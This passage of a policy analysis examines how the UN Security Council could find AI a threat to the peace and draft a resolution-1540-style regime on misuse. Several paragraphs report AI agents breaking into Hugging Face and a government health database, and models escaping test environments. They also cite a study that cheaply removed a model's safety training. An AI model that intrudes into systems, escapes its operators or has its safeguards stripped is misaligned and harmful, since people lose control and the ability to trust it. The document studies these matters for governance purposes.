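Cyber weapons fall outside resolution 1540, so a finding about them would go further beyond what the Council has already decided. De Souza Dias considers ransomware and attacks through widely used software good candidates for such a finding. She gives the example of NotPetya, malicious software that in 2017 hit Ukrainian state banks and the country's main airport, and shut down automatic sensors at the Chernobyl nuclear site, where staff had to monitor radiation by hand. If AI enabled criminal gangs to mount such attacks routinely, the link to physical harm would be fairly easy to show. However, these candidates are her own, and she cites no case in which the Council found a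 cyberattack to be a threat to the peace.

### A named project

For a single state's or company's project, the closest precedent is North Korea in 2006. The Council identified one government and one planned act, and said in advance that the act would be a clear threat. The Council could still find that a project inside one country is a threat to the peace, as it has with civil wars, if the project endangers other countries.

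The Council would need to know where the project is, what the system will probably be able to do and why its developer cannot keep it safe. Satellite images of a data centre and records of chip purchases could help locate the project, but they reveal little about the system's abilities or the developer's failure to keep it safe. For that, Council members would need test results, internal documents or testimony from employees. They might also point to the developer's conduct, such as refusing to let outsiders test a model that had already escaped its test environment.

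In several respects, a nuclear test is a much easier case than AI development. Seismometers can detect one from thousands of kilometres away, and governments agree on what it means. North Korea had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from having nuclear weapons, before announcing its withdrawal, so the Council could judge its conduct against an existing rule. No comparable treaty forbids training a powerful AI model. The owner of an AI project could argue that it was lawfully doing the same as its competitors, and ask why the Council had singled it out.

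The Council would need to justify naming some developers and not others, because this finding is the most open to the charge of pretext. It could apply the same published test to every developer, such as a minimum security standard for model weights, and name only those that failed. That finding would be much easier to defend than one based on a developer's nationality.

### AI systems out of control

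If AI systems had escaped their operators and were spreading across borders, the Ebola resolution would be the obvious model. With Ebola, the Council had no aggressor to condemn or order to withdraw. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that Ebola "was not the making of any of our countries". The Council still determined that the outbreak was a threat to the peace because of how far it had spread and what it might cause if nobody contained it.

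A similar finding on AI would need evidence that the systems were still running, that their operators had tried and failed to stop them, and that they were causing physical harm or were likely to. The incidents of 2026 do not meet that standard. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation reports. These incidents make a future loss of control more plausible. On their own, they would better support an investigation or a "likely to endanger" finding than a determination under Article 39.

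Expert evidence would matter a great deal. In its 2014 resolution on Ebola, the Council cited the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, might play a similar part. But it lacks the WHO's formal power to declare an emergency, and it would depend heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

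The comparison with Ebola is weakest on the states involved. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had written to the UN asking for help, and no Council member had an interest in denying the outbreak. An AI system's developer and its home government might both insist that the situation was under control, since admitting otherwise could expose them to lawsuits and sanctions. The Council might also have much less time to act. Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks when it acted in that crisis. In 2020 it took almost four months after the WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic to adopt a resolution, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so over five days.

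### The race to build stronger AI

The broadest finding the Council could make is that competition to build more powerful AI is itself a threat to the peace, whoever takes part. Supporters of such a finding would argue that rivalry pushes developers to release or use systems before they know how to control them, so acting against one project would only help the others.

To find that competition between AI companies threatens the peace, the Council would need evidence about the whole industry. This could include internal records showing that companies had shortened safety tests to keep up with rivals, or public statements by their leaders that they could not slow down alone. Such evidence may well exist, but it would be evidence of a pressure that makes many different accidents more likely, not of a specific accident.

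The precedents offer limited help. The 1992 statement covers general trends, and in it the leaders also stressed the need to avoid "excessive and destabilizing accumulations" of arms. But when they called proliferation a threat, they meant the spread of weapons to new owners. The Council never called the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union such a threat, although their arsenals could have destroyed much of the world. An AI race among the leading powers resembles that arms race more than it resembles proliferation.

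Governments sympathetic to Council action have also chosen narrower language. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security that acknowledged serious risks from the technology's "irresponsible use", in the words of Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Acknowledging risks from use does not amount to saying that AI development is itself dangerous.

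The Council could still use the COVID-19 formula and say that an uncontrolled race is "likely to endanger" peace. Under Chapter VI it could then investigate or recommend steps such as talks on a joint slowdown. As a middle course, the Council could make a finding about training runs above a certain size. Like a finding about the race, this would cover every developer, but it would identify a physical activity that states could measure and prohibit. The Council would then have to explain why runs of that size were dangerous when slightly smaller ones were not.

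### Speculation, civilian use and attribution

Opponents of any of these findings could say that the harm is speculative. The word "threat" is a partial answer, since it refers to something that has not yet happened. De Souza Dias likewise distinguishes a threat to the peace from a breach, which occurs when the threatened event happens. Security Council Report adds a practical reason to act early: the dangers of a new technology may become clear only after wide deployment, when they are harder to contain.

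But de Souza Dias also says that a threat implies imminence, which is harder to show for AI. In the earlier cases, Council members extrapolated from something they could observe, such as rising case numbers or an announced test. For AI they would need a comparable starting point, perhaps repeated escapes by a model that was about to become much more capable. The objection is therefore strong against a finding that the AI race threatens the peace, but much weaker against a finding about terrorists whom a model has already helped.

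The Council is also badly placed to gather such evidence. In October 2024 all fifteen members agreed in a presidential statement to pay more systematic attention to scientific developments, an idea Switzerland and others had promoted. But attempts to obtain regular analysis from the Secretary-General failed, according to Security Council Report.

Governments with large AI industries might object instead that AI is mostly civilian. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". Lawyers often cite the opinion to show that the Charter is neutral between technologies, but it helps only a little against this objection because it addressed the use of force, not threats from civilian industry. The Ebola precedent is a better reply, since an epidemic is entirely civilian. De Souza Dias also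 points out that armed forces depend on private companies for much of their computing, so damage to civilian systems can easily reach military ones.

The objection is still a good reason for careful drafting. According to the chair's summary of UN talks on cybersecurity, quoted by de Souza Dias, states stressed that their concern was "the misuse of technologies, not the technologies themselves". If the Council declared AI in general a threat to the peace, its finding would also cover translation software and cancer screening tools, and could provide a basis for sanctions on almost any technology company. A finding that named a use, an incident or a class of dangerous systems would be easier to defend and would probably attract more votes.

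Attribution is difficult in cases involving software. Attackers can hide their location, and tracing an attack to one computer may not show who ordered it. A runaway AI system may act without anyone having ordered it to. De Souza Dias notes that international law usually holds a state responsible for a private group's acts only if there is proof that the state had effective control over the specific operation.

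The Council does not have to solve this problem first, because Article 39 requires it to determine whether a threat exists, not who caused it. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed almost 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council condemned the attack as a threat to peace and security and blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. Islamist militants had in fact planted the bombs, but the Council's mistake about the culprit did not make the attack any less of a threat.

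The mistake would have been more serious if the Council had imposed sanctions based on it. The Council has to know who was at fault before it freezes a company's assets or embargoes a state, but not before it orders all states to secure their data centres or look for copies of an escaped model.

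## A resolution 1540 for AI: duties to stop misuse by non-state actors

The Security Council has ordered all states to police private groups before. Resolution 1373 of 2001 required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. Resolution 1540 is the closer model for AI misuse because it deals with dangerous technology in private hands.

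### What resolution 1540 requires

The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) repeats the Council's 1992 finding that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. The Council then acts under Chapter VII, without naming an article, and uses the word "decides" to impose three duties on all states:

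- They must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use these weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to do those things, or to attempt, assist or finance them.
- They must control the weapons and "related materials" at home. This means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports, including the finance and transport behind an export.

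Other parts of the text use weaker language. The Council only "calls upon" states to report on what they have done and to draw up control lists of goods that need an export licence. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* describes the reports as required, but a state that never sent one could fairly argue that it broke no duty.

A footnote defines three terms. A non-state actor is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned, so the term covers smuggling firms as well as terrorist cells. Means of delivery are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry the weapons. Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. They count only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers them or a national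 control list includes them, and this condition is the most important part of the resolution for AI.

### How the sponsors won over the doubters

President George W. Bush called for the resolution in September 2003, and the permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves before showing it to the elected members. In February 2004, during those talks, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that supplied other states' nuclear programmes. Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a wider worry at the time about the "privatization of proliferation", in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers sold weapons-related goods and knowledge to governments.

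Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, feared that the Council would use the resolution against it. India, which had no seat, objected to the Council's "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Many non-aligned states also disliked the text because it dealt at length with proliferation but only briefly with disarmament, while the five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and intended to keep them.

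The final text addresses these complaints in several ways. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters the rights and obligations of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. The Council calls on states to strengthen only those treaties "to which they are parties", which suited India and Pakistan because neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the preamble, the Council promises an effective response to proliferation "henceforth", a word Pakistan could read as excluding the earlier Khan affair. The Council set up the monitoring committee for at most two years. At China's insistence, the sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting shipments. Britain's ambassador told an open debate that the text did not authorise enforcement against any state, which would require a new Council decision.

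The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. Pakistan voted in favour but repeated that the Council could not legislate for the world. Pakistan passed an export control law that September, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. Both governments had other reasons to legislate. Pakistan faced the Khan scandal, and India wanted nuclear cooperation with the United States. But India has moved well away from its earlier objections. In February 2026 it trained officials from nine Asian and African countries to carry out the resolution, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

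### Reports, matrices and experts

Resolution 1540 has no sanctions attached. A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors its implementation with help from a group of experts. For each state, the experts maintain a table, called a matrix, that lists the obligations and the national laws and measures that meet them. The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently in resolution 2663 of November 2022, which extended it to 30 November 2032.

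Nearly every state has formally taken part. In August 2025 the Council heard that 185 states had submitted a first report and eight had not, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Forty-eight had produced national action plans, and 24 had asked for help. In March 2026 the number of first reports was unchanged, and 157 states had a designated contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

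These figures are weak evidence of whether controls work. The Stimson Center reports that a 2020 survey reached the contact points of 105 states and received 34 replies, and that many of those who replied were unclear about their role. The committee's 2016 review found that states had put more measures in place since 2011, but that many still had gaps in how they secured dangerous materials. The resolution requires export controls, yet only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional organisation, had national export control legislation by March 2026. States are updating their matrices for the next full review, due by December 2027.

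Progress has been slow partly because the resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws but leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. The experts can do little to help because they have no mandate to approach a government that has not asked for them, or to tell it which of its gaps is the most dangerous. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide for states. The committee published its first, a voluntary guide on export controls, about fourteen years later.

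Council members also disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. The committee must approve every proposal from the group, and any member can object. The United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia insists that the committee direct them strictly and accuses others of stretching the group's mandate. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. Three of the nine expert posts were vacant in March 2026.

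The committee had no chair then either, because Council members could not agree on who should lead its subsidiary bodies in 2026. Monthly Council presidents were filling in. A dispute over sanctions on Iran, unrelated to this committee's work, had caused the deadlock, which was in its eighth month in August, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). Members did adopt the committee's programme for the year, though the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* warned that such consensus "cannot be taken for granted". Unrelated disputes could also hold up a committee on AI with the same membership and procedures.

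### Can the Council legislate?

Before 2001 the Council used Chapter VII to address particular situations, such as Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, and its measures were supposed to end when the situation did. Paul Szasz, a former UN legal official, argued in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002) that resolution 1373 was different because it laid down general rules with no link to one country and no end date. He welcomed the change because he thought treaties were too slow for some dangers and the Council could fill the gap if it used the new power prudently.

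Matthew Happold took the opposite view in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003). He argued that Chapter VII allows the Council only to respond to specific threats, not to make general rules about terrorism. Non-aligned governments have made a more political version of this argument for two decades. They say that a body of fifteen states, five of them permanent members with vetoes, should not write laws for states that had no part in drafting them, and that the General Assembly should deal with non-state actors and weapons of mass destruction because every state has a seat there.

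Stefan Talmon defended legislative resolutions in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). He argued that Article 39 does not confine a threat to one place or event, so the Council may treat a general phenomenon as a threat and impose general duties to meet it. Those duties must be necessary and proportionate, and should reflect the general will of the UN's members. Talmon saw this kind of lawmaking as an exception for urgent, fairly narrow problems, not a replacement for treaties.

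Talmon's position fits both the Charter's text and what states have done since. Almost all of them have reported under resolution 1540, and the Council has repeatedly renewed the committee without any state leaving the system in protest. But states have not accepted unlimited Council authority, because the non-aligned states have kept their objection on record. A resolution against AI-assisted biological weapons would probably stay within Talmon's limits, but a complete licensing code for the AI industry would be much harder to defend because it would resemble a treaty written by the Council's fifteen members for all 193 UN member states.

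The complaint about unequal treatment would also change with AI. In 2004 the permanent members were restricting everyone else's access to weapons they kept for themselves. Under an AI resolution, the heaviest duties would fall on developers in the United States and China. Other governments would worry more about losing access to models they rely on but cannot build. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made this argument to the Council in September 2026, calling the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries and the rest part of the biggest risk, according to Xinhua.

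### How far resolution 1540 already covers AI

Resolution 1540 covers weapons however a group obtains them, so every state must already forbid a cult from making a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, and forbid anyone from knowingly helping it. The ban may not cover a developer that didn't know its model was answering the cult's questions, because under criminal law an accomplice must normally know what the help is for.

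The duty to control related materials might apply to the developer, but only if AI models count as related materials. The word "technology" is broad enough to include them, but a treaty, an arrangement or a national list must also cover them. For biology the main arrangement is the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting states that agrees common control lists. The group already covers some software. In 2021 the United States, following the group, began to control certain programs for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. But such entries describe specialised tools, not general-purpose models, and the group exempts information in the public domain. There would be a good case for exempting a model whose weights anyone can download.

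A government could close this gap itself through its national control list. The US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its list, but the next administration announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. In resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council encouraged states to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction. This provision is not binding, but it gives governments a reason to discuss AI under resolution 1540 without asking the Council for anything new. Some have started doing so. UNODA reports that AI was a central theme of a forum on export controls that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026, partly to promote resolution 1540.

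### Amodei's proposal to the Council

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council by video link that AI was the most important issue in global security. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed common standards for testing models, a system for notifying others of serious AI incidents, and ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and verify each other's commitments.

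Taken alone, the ban would add little to resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means. The law lacks a duty on the companies whose models might help, and a way to check that they comply. Amodei's points on testing and verification address that gap, but governments would find them the hardest to accept. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

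Some specialists think the approach is premature. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published three weeks before Amodei spoke, argues that agreement requires a shared sense of danger, which the United States, China and Russia lack. He thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin, because each extra participant makes a deal harder. He also doubts the danger itself, arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may well infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this.

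Lewis is persuasive about where to start, because the permanent members settled most of resolution 1540 among themselves and an AI text would need at least Washington and Beijing to agree first. The day after Amodei's speech, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* likewise looked to the two presidents to take the lead on AI and biological weapons. Lewis's argument about the use of biological weapons is weaker. The risk of infection deters an army more than it deters a group that wants mass death and is willing to die. He also counts only two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car, and leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

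### A model resolution, clause by clause

Suppose the Council wanted a resolution on misuse that did more than repeat the existing ban. After finding that AI-assisted acquisition of these weapons by non-state actors threatens the peace, it would have to say which AI systems the duties cover:

> "*Decides* that a 'covered model' is an AI model that exceeds the training threshold in Annex A or that, in the tests in Annex B, substantially helps people without specialist training make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon."

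A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply because a developer knows how much it will use before training starts. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model can be more useful to a weapon maker than a large general one.

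Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take a tenth as many in 27 months and about a sixty-fourth in four years. The Council could keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover universities and eventually hobbyists, along with many harmless models.

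Testing for the dangerous ability itself avoids this problem but creates another. Whether a model gives "substantial help" depends on what people could do without it. If testers compare each new model with the tools already available to the public, a model must give more help to count as dangerous as those tools improve. Every model might then pass because it adds little, while the total help available to a terrorist kept growing. The annex should therefore fix the comparison, for instance to what a person could do with textbooks and a search engine before AI models existed.

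The next clause adapts the prohibition in resolution 1540:

> "*Decides* that all States shall prohibit any non-State actor from acquiring a covered model in order to make such weapons, and that 'acquiring' includes copying its weights and obtaining the use of it without its safeguards."

The Council adopted resolution 1540 in 2004 with physical items in mind. An owner can notice that a canister of nerve agent is missing, but someone can copy model weights without removing the original. A person can also use a model over the internet for months without possessing it. The clause covers copying a model and using one without safeguards. It excludes ordinary use of a protected chatbot, because including that would place a large part of humanity under suspicion.

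The words "in order to make such weapons" are essential too. Resolution 1540 forbids private possession of weapons outright. A similar ban on possessing covered models would criminalize the companies that build them, since a private developer is normally a non-state actor under the resolution's definition. It would be unwise to rest an industry's legality on the argument that a licensed company acts under the "lawful authority" of a state. It is cleaner to prohibit the purpose and regulate the model, much as states already do with fermenters that can produce either vaccines or anthrax.

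Publishing a model's weights, known as open-weight release, needs a rule of its own because nobody can reverse it:

> "*Decides* that all States shall prevent the publication of a covered model's weights unless a national authority has tested the model, including with its safeguards removed, and approved the release."

Testing has to include the stripped version because users can remove safeguards cheaply. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of one of Meta's open models for less than 200 dollars. But an honest authority could hardly ever approve the release of a model that is covered because it gives substantial help with weapons. For such models the clause is close to a ban, and its sponsors should expect governments to read it that way. China would have commercial reasons to resist, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba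 have built much of their following on open models. Governments without large developers of their own would resist for the reason Delangue gave.

The clause would also do nothing about weights that are already public, since no state could find every copy. As the cost of a given capability falls, some developer in a country with weak enforcement will sooner or later publish a model that has it, even if others have kept theirs closed. The clause can offer at most a delay, perhaps of a few years, in which governments could strengthen their defences against an attack.

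Companies that keep their weights private would have security duties:

> "*Decides* that all States shall require developers to protect the weights of covered models to the standard in Annex C, to record every copy and to report any theft without delay."

The annex is meant to avoid the vagueness of "appropriate effective". It could borrow the five security levels described in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The third level, meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly fits a resolution on non-state actors. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable states. There is a case for requiring stronger security for the most dangerous models, because a thief working for a government might resell or leak what they stole.

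A duty to record copies of a model's weights would do little to detect theft. Nuclear inspectors weigh material and compare the result with the books, so a missing kilogram can reveal a theft. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer's inventory would still balance. Records of who had access to the weights, and alarms on unusually large transfers out of the data centre, would be more useful.

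The Council could also use the companies that rent out computing power:

> "*Decides* that all States shall require providers of computing power above the amount in Annex D to verify their customers' identity and refuse service to those seeking to make such weapons."

Private firms already do similar screening. According to UNODA, the logistics company DHL told the UN's experts in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Cloud companies could check their customers against the same lists, and could also spot those renting enough chips to train a covered model.

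Providers would be much less likely to spot someone running a stolen model. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough fast memory to run a model with a trillion weights, if each weight takes up one byte. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent that much computing power. If Annex D set the threshold low enough to include one server, providers would have to investigate all of them. Providers would also need to know what each customer was computing, which many businesses would refuse to disclose.

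On reporting, the drafters could be firmer than in 2004:

> "*Decides* that all States shall report to the Committee within six months on their implementation of this resolution, and shall notify it within 72 hours of the theft of a covered model or its use in an attempt to make such weapons."

The notice of incidents would write into law something several speakers asked for in September 2026. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents had done. But the committee would have fifteen member governments, some of them rivals with active spy agencies, and a detailed notice that a certain model had helped with a certain pathogen would be useful to an attacker. States should therefore send the committee a short notice and keep the technical details for a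 small group of experts with secure facilities.

All of the annexes would need frequent revision, and a committee that decides by consensus would be poorly suited to this because one member could block changes to the training threshold just by withholding agreement. Resolution 1540 has a better design, though perhaps by accident. Its definition of related materials refers to outside arrangements and national lists, so the Australia Group can add a new item without a Council vote. An AI resolution could likewise refer to standards maintained by a technical body. However, China and Russia do not belong to the Australia Group, and they would want a seat on any body whose lists bound them.

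A last clause would leave the AI industry alone and deal with laboratory supplies:

> "*Decides* that all States shall require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen each order for dangerous sequences and to verify the customer."

A duty to screen DNA orders would be the one least weakened by cheaper AI. Once a dangerous model can run on an ordinary computer, governments will have no developer to license or large chip order to detect, but anyone building a virus from a digital design will still need the DNA. In 2025, however, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of the orders, though updated software then caught most of them. Laboratories can also make DNA with their own machines, so the duty would have to cover the sellers of those machines. Governments could start before the Council acts, since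 resolution 1540 already obliges them to control biological materials and equipment on the relevant lists.

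## What counter-terrorism resolutions already require on new technology

An AI model could help a terrorist group in ways that don't involve biological weapons, such as writing recruitment messages, running a fake charity appeal or planning a drone attack on a power station. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001 after the 9/11 attacks, covers much of this help, which falls outside Resolution 1540.

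### The duties in resolution 1373

In the preamble, the Council states that the 9/11 attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", are a threat to international peace and security. If terrorists used an AI system in an attack across borders, Council members would not need to debate whether the attack was serious enough to count as a threat, because the Council settled that question for all acts of international terrorism in 2001.

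Acting under Chapter VII, the Council then "decides" on binding duties for all states. They must make it a crime to fund terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt them, and forbid anyone on their territory to supply those people with funds, economic resources or financial services. States must also deny terrorists safe haven, stop them from recruiting and obtaining weapons, treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, warn other states of planned attacks and help with their investigations.

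A later paragraph only "calls upon" states to exchange information faster, including on terrorists' "use of communications technologies". So the Council mentioned technology from the start, but in a passage that reads as a recommendation.

The Council did not define terrorism. It came close in resolution 1566 of 2004, which describes acts that are intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, that aim to terrorise the public or coerce a government, and that are offences under existing anti-terrorism treaties. But the resolution did not order states to use this description in their own laws, so each government still writes its own definition of the crime that resolution 1373 obliges it to punish.

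### The Committee, the Directorate and country visits

The Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, monitors the resolution. At first, states described their laws in written reports, and the Committee sent back questions. Every UN member eventually filed a first report. But a government can describe a law that it never enforces, and diplomats in New York had little means of checking. In 2004 the Council gave the Committee a professional staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), and in March 2005 the first team of experts went to Morocco.

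CTED prepares for a visit by comparing the state's laws and earlier answers with a standard survey of what the resolutions require. If the government agrees to receive a team, experts spend several days with its ministries, police, prosecutors, bank supervisors and border guards, often joined by specialists from bodies such as Interpol. At an airport, they might check whether the officer at the desk can search the national watch list. The team then drafts findings and recommendations, the government comments on them, and the Committee sends it a final report. CTED checks what has changed on a follow-up visit, sometimes years later. According to the UN's transcript, CTED's deputy head told the Council in August 2026 that it had made five such visits in the previous six months, to Italy, Jamaica, Japan, Tajikistan and Togo.

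This system is stronger than the one for resolution 1540, but it still depends on states' consent, and the Committee cannot punish a state that ignores its advice.

It also depends on American support. As Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) explains, the United States drafts the resolutions that extend CTED's mandate, and the latest renewal was due in December 2025, when the UN was cutting its budget. CTED was still at work the following August, but at the same meeting the American representative warned that the United States would not support institutions that were "redundant, mismanaged, or misaligned with our priorities". A new assignment on AI would have to compete with existing work for staff.

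### From passenger records to drones

The Council went furthest on technology in resolution 2396 of December 2017. It adopted the resolution under Chapter VII because thousands of foreigners who had fought for ISIL in Syria and Iraq were returning home or moving elsewhere. The Council "decides" that states shall require airlines to send them passengers' details in advance. States must also develop the ability to collect and analyse passenger name records, the data travellers give when booking, and must build watch lists of known and suspected terrorists. They must also set up systems to collect biometric data, which "could include" fingerprints, photographs and facial recognition.

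These duties bind every UN member. The Council's binding counter-terrorism texts come closest to addressing AI in an order that encourages governments to use facial recognition, which is a form of AI.

The Council urged the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to work out the technical detail by setting a standard for passenger name records. The agency adopted new standards in 2020. The same division of labour would suit AI, but AI has no equivalent agency with decades of experience in setting standards that nearly every state follows.

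The Council has been much more cautious about technologies that terrorists themselves use. On 28 and 29 October 2022, the Counter-Terrorism Committee met in Mumbai and New Delhi and adopted the Delhi Declaration, which is not binding. It covers the internet and social media, new payment methods and online fundraising, and drones. In it, the Committee said it would draw up guiding principles for states, which would also be non-binding.

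In a presidential statement that December, the Council condemned the flow of drones and their components to ISIL and Al-Qaida, but only "encouraged" states to disrupt the networks that buy them, according to Oneindia's *Under India's presidency, UNSC underscores obligation of nations to curb terror activities*. A year later the Committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones, which CTED now promotes as practical guidance. A set of principles on financial technology, named after Algeria, followed in January 2025. The remaining set was to cover information and communications technology, the category that best fits AI.

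Airlines got binding rules and drone makers got only guidance, partly because airlines already held passenger data and the United States and the European Union already required them to hand it over. The Council was making an existing practice universal. States had no common practice on selling drones or moderating online platforms, and they disagreed about how much speech a government should control. AI today looks more like drones and online platforms than like airlines. Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power might become an exception if the main AI powers first adopted them at home.

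### The statement of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism at a meeting called by France. It had already adopted the December 2022 statement and another in January 2025, mainly about Africa, so UN News and other outlets were wrong to call the 2026 statement the first in five years. In the 2025 statement, Council members repeated the duties on financing, recruitment and weapons but added none on technology (UN, 2025).

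The 2026 statement covers technology more fully. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, and particular concern about the internet. The Council cited drone attacks on critical infrastructure and public places, drone incursions into them, and the use of drones to smuggle drugs and arms. It also recognised that new technology may help governments fight terrorism. In response, it emphasised that states need to cooperate.

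It is less clear whether the statement names AI. Xinhua's summary does not mention it. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a sentence that lists AI alongside drones, satellites and social media, but attributes it to a "press statement", and the sentence may come from a speech at the meeting. The legal effect is the same either way, because a presidential statement that expresses concern about AI adds no duty to those in resolution 1373, and the phrase "other technologies", which Xinhua reports, is broad enough to include AI.

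Members' speeches five weeks earlier help explain why, as UN News had reported, the drafting talks over which groups to name were tense. The American representative listed drug cartels and "violent left-wing extremists" among the main terrorist threats. Pakistan's representative spoke of "state terrorism" under foreign occupation and of groups that attack Pakistan from Afghanistan with support from its "eastern neighbor", meaning India. Russia's representative complained of double standards over the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines and Ukrainian attacks on civilians, according to the UN's *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da’esh’s Expansive, Adaptive Network* (2026). Governments that disagree this much can still jointly condemn the attacks of 2001, but they would find it much harder to agree whose use of AI counts as terrorist.

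### How terrorists have used AI

UN officials now mention AI in most of their briefings on terrorism. The UN (2026) reported that in February 2026 speakers in the Council cited ISIL's increased use of cryptocurrencies, cyber tools, drones and advanced AI. In August CTED's deputy head said that terrorist groups were using AI tools to spread propaganda, recruit supporters, raise funds and improve their operations. Neither she nor the other UN official who spoke that day described a specific attack that depended on AI.

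The public evidence that terrorists use new technology is strongest for propaganda. In 2024 ISIL supporters circulated news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters. The evidence on drones is also solid, though most of it concerns commercial aircraft steered by a person. The Council heard in August that ISIL's West African branch was increasingly able to acquire and use drones, and a UN document from the General Assembly's 2025–26 session records cases of terrorists modifying drones as well as flying them.

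AI played some part in at least one bombing. On 17 May 2025 a man blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called it terrorism. US prosecutors said that he had used an AI chat program to research powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel, and that an accomplice had shipped him about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate. Instructions for such bombs are decades old, so the case does not show that he needed AI, and the shipment may have mattered more.

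Forecasts make up much of the rest. One widely quoted UN study, *Algorithms and Terrorism*, found no confirmed use of AI in a terrorist attack. Koithara's article *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely', calls for urgent action* reports that 44 per cent of the 27 experts surveyed for the study thought malicious use of AI by terrorists was "very likely" and the others thought it "somewhat likely". The study dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so its finding of no confirmed cases is out of date, though the article presents it as new in 2025. The survey is also weak evidence because it was small and measured how likely experts thought such use was, not how much harm it would do.

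The record therefore supports guidance on propaganda and fundraising better than it supports emergency measures. But it is a poor basis for judging what terrorists could do next. No terrorist directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but their intrusion shows that the ability already exists, and a terrorist group would mainly need access to it.

### A duty to punish an undefined crime

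Human rights lawyers have for two decades criticised resolution 1373 for requiring every government to punish terrorism severely while letting each one decide what the word meant. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised counter-terrorism laws in the decade after 9/11, many with very broad definitions of terrorism. In 2014 Saudi Arabia's interior ministry issued regulations that classed the promotion of atheism as terrorism. Martin Scheinin, the first UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, proposed in 2010 that the Council replace the resolution with one not adopted under Chapter VII.

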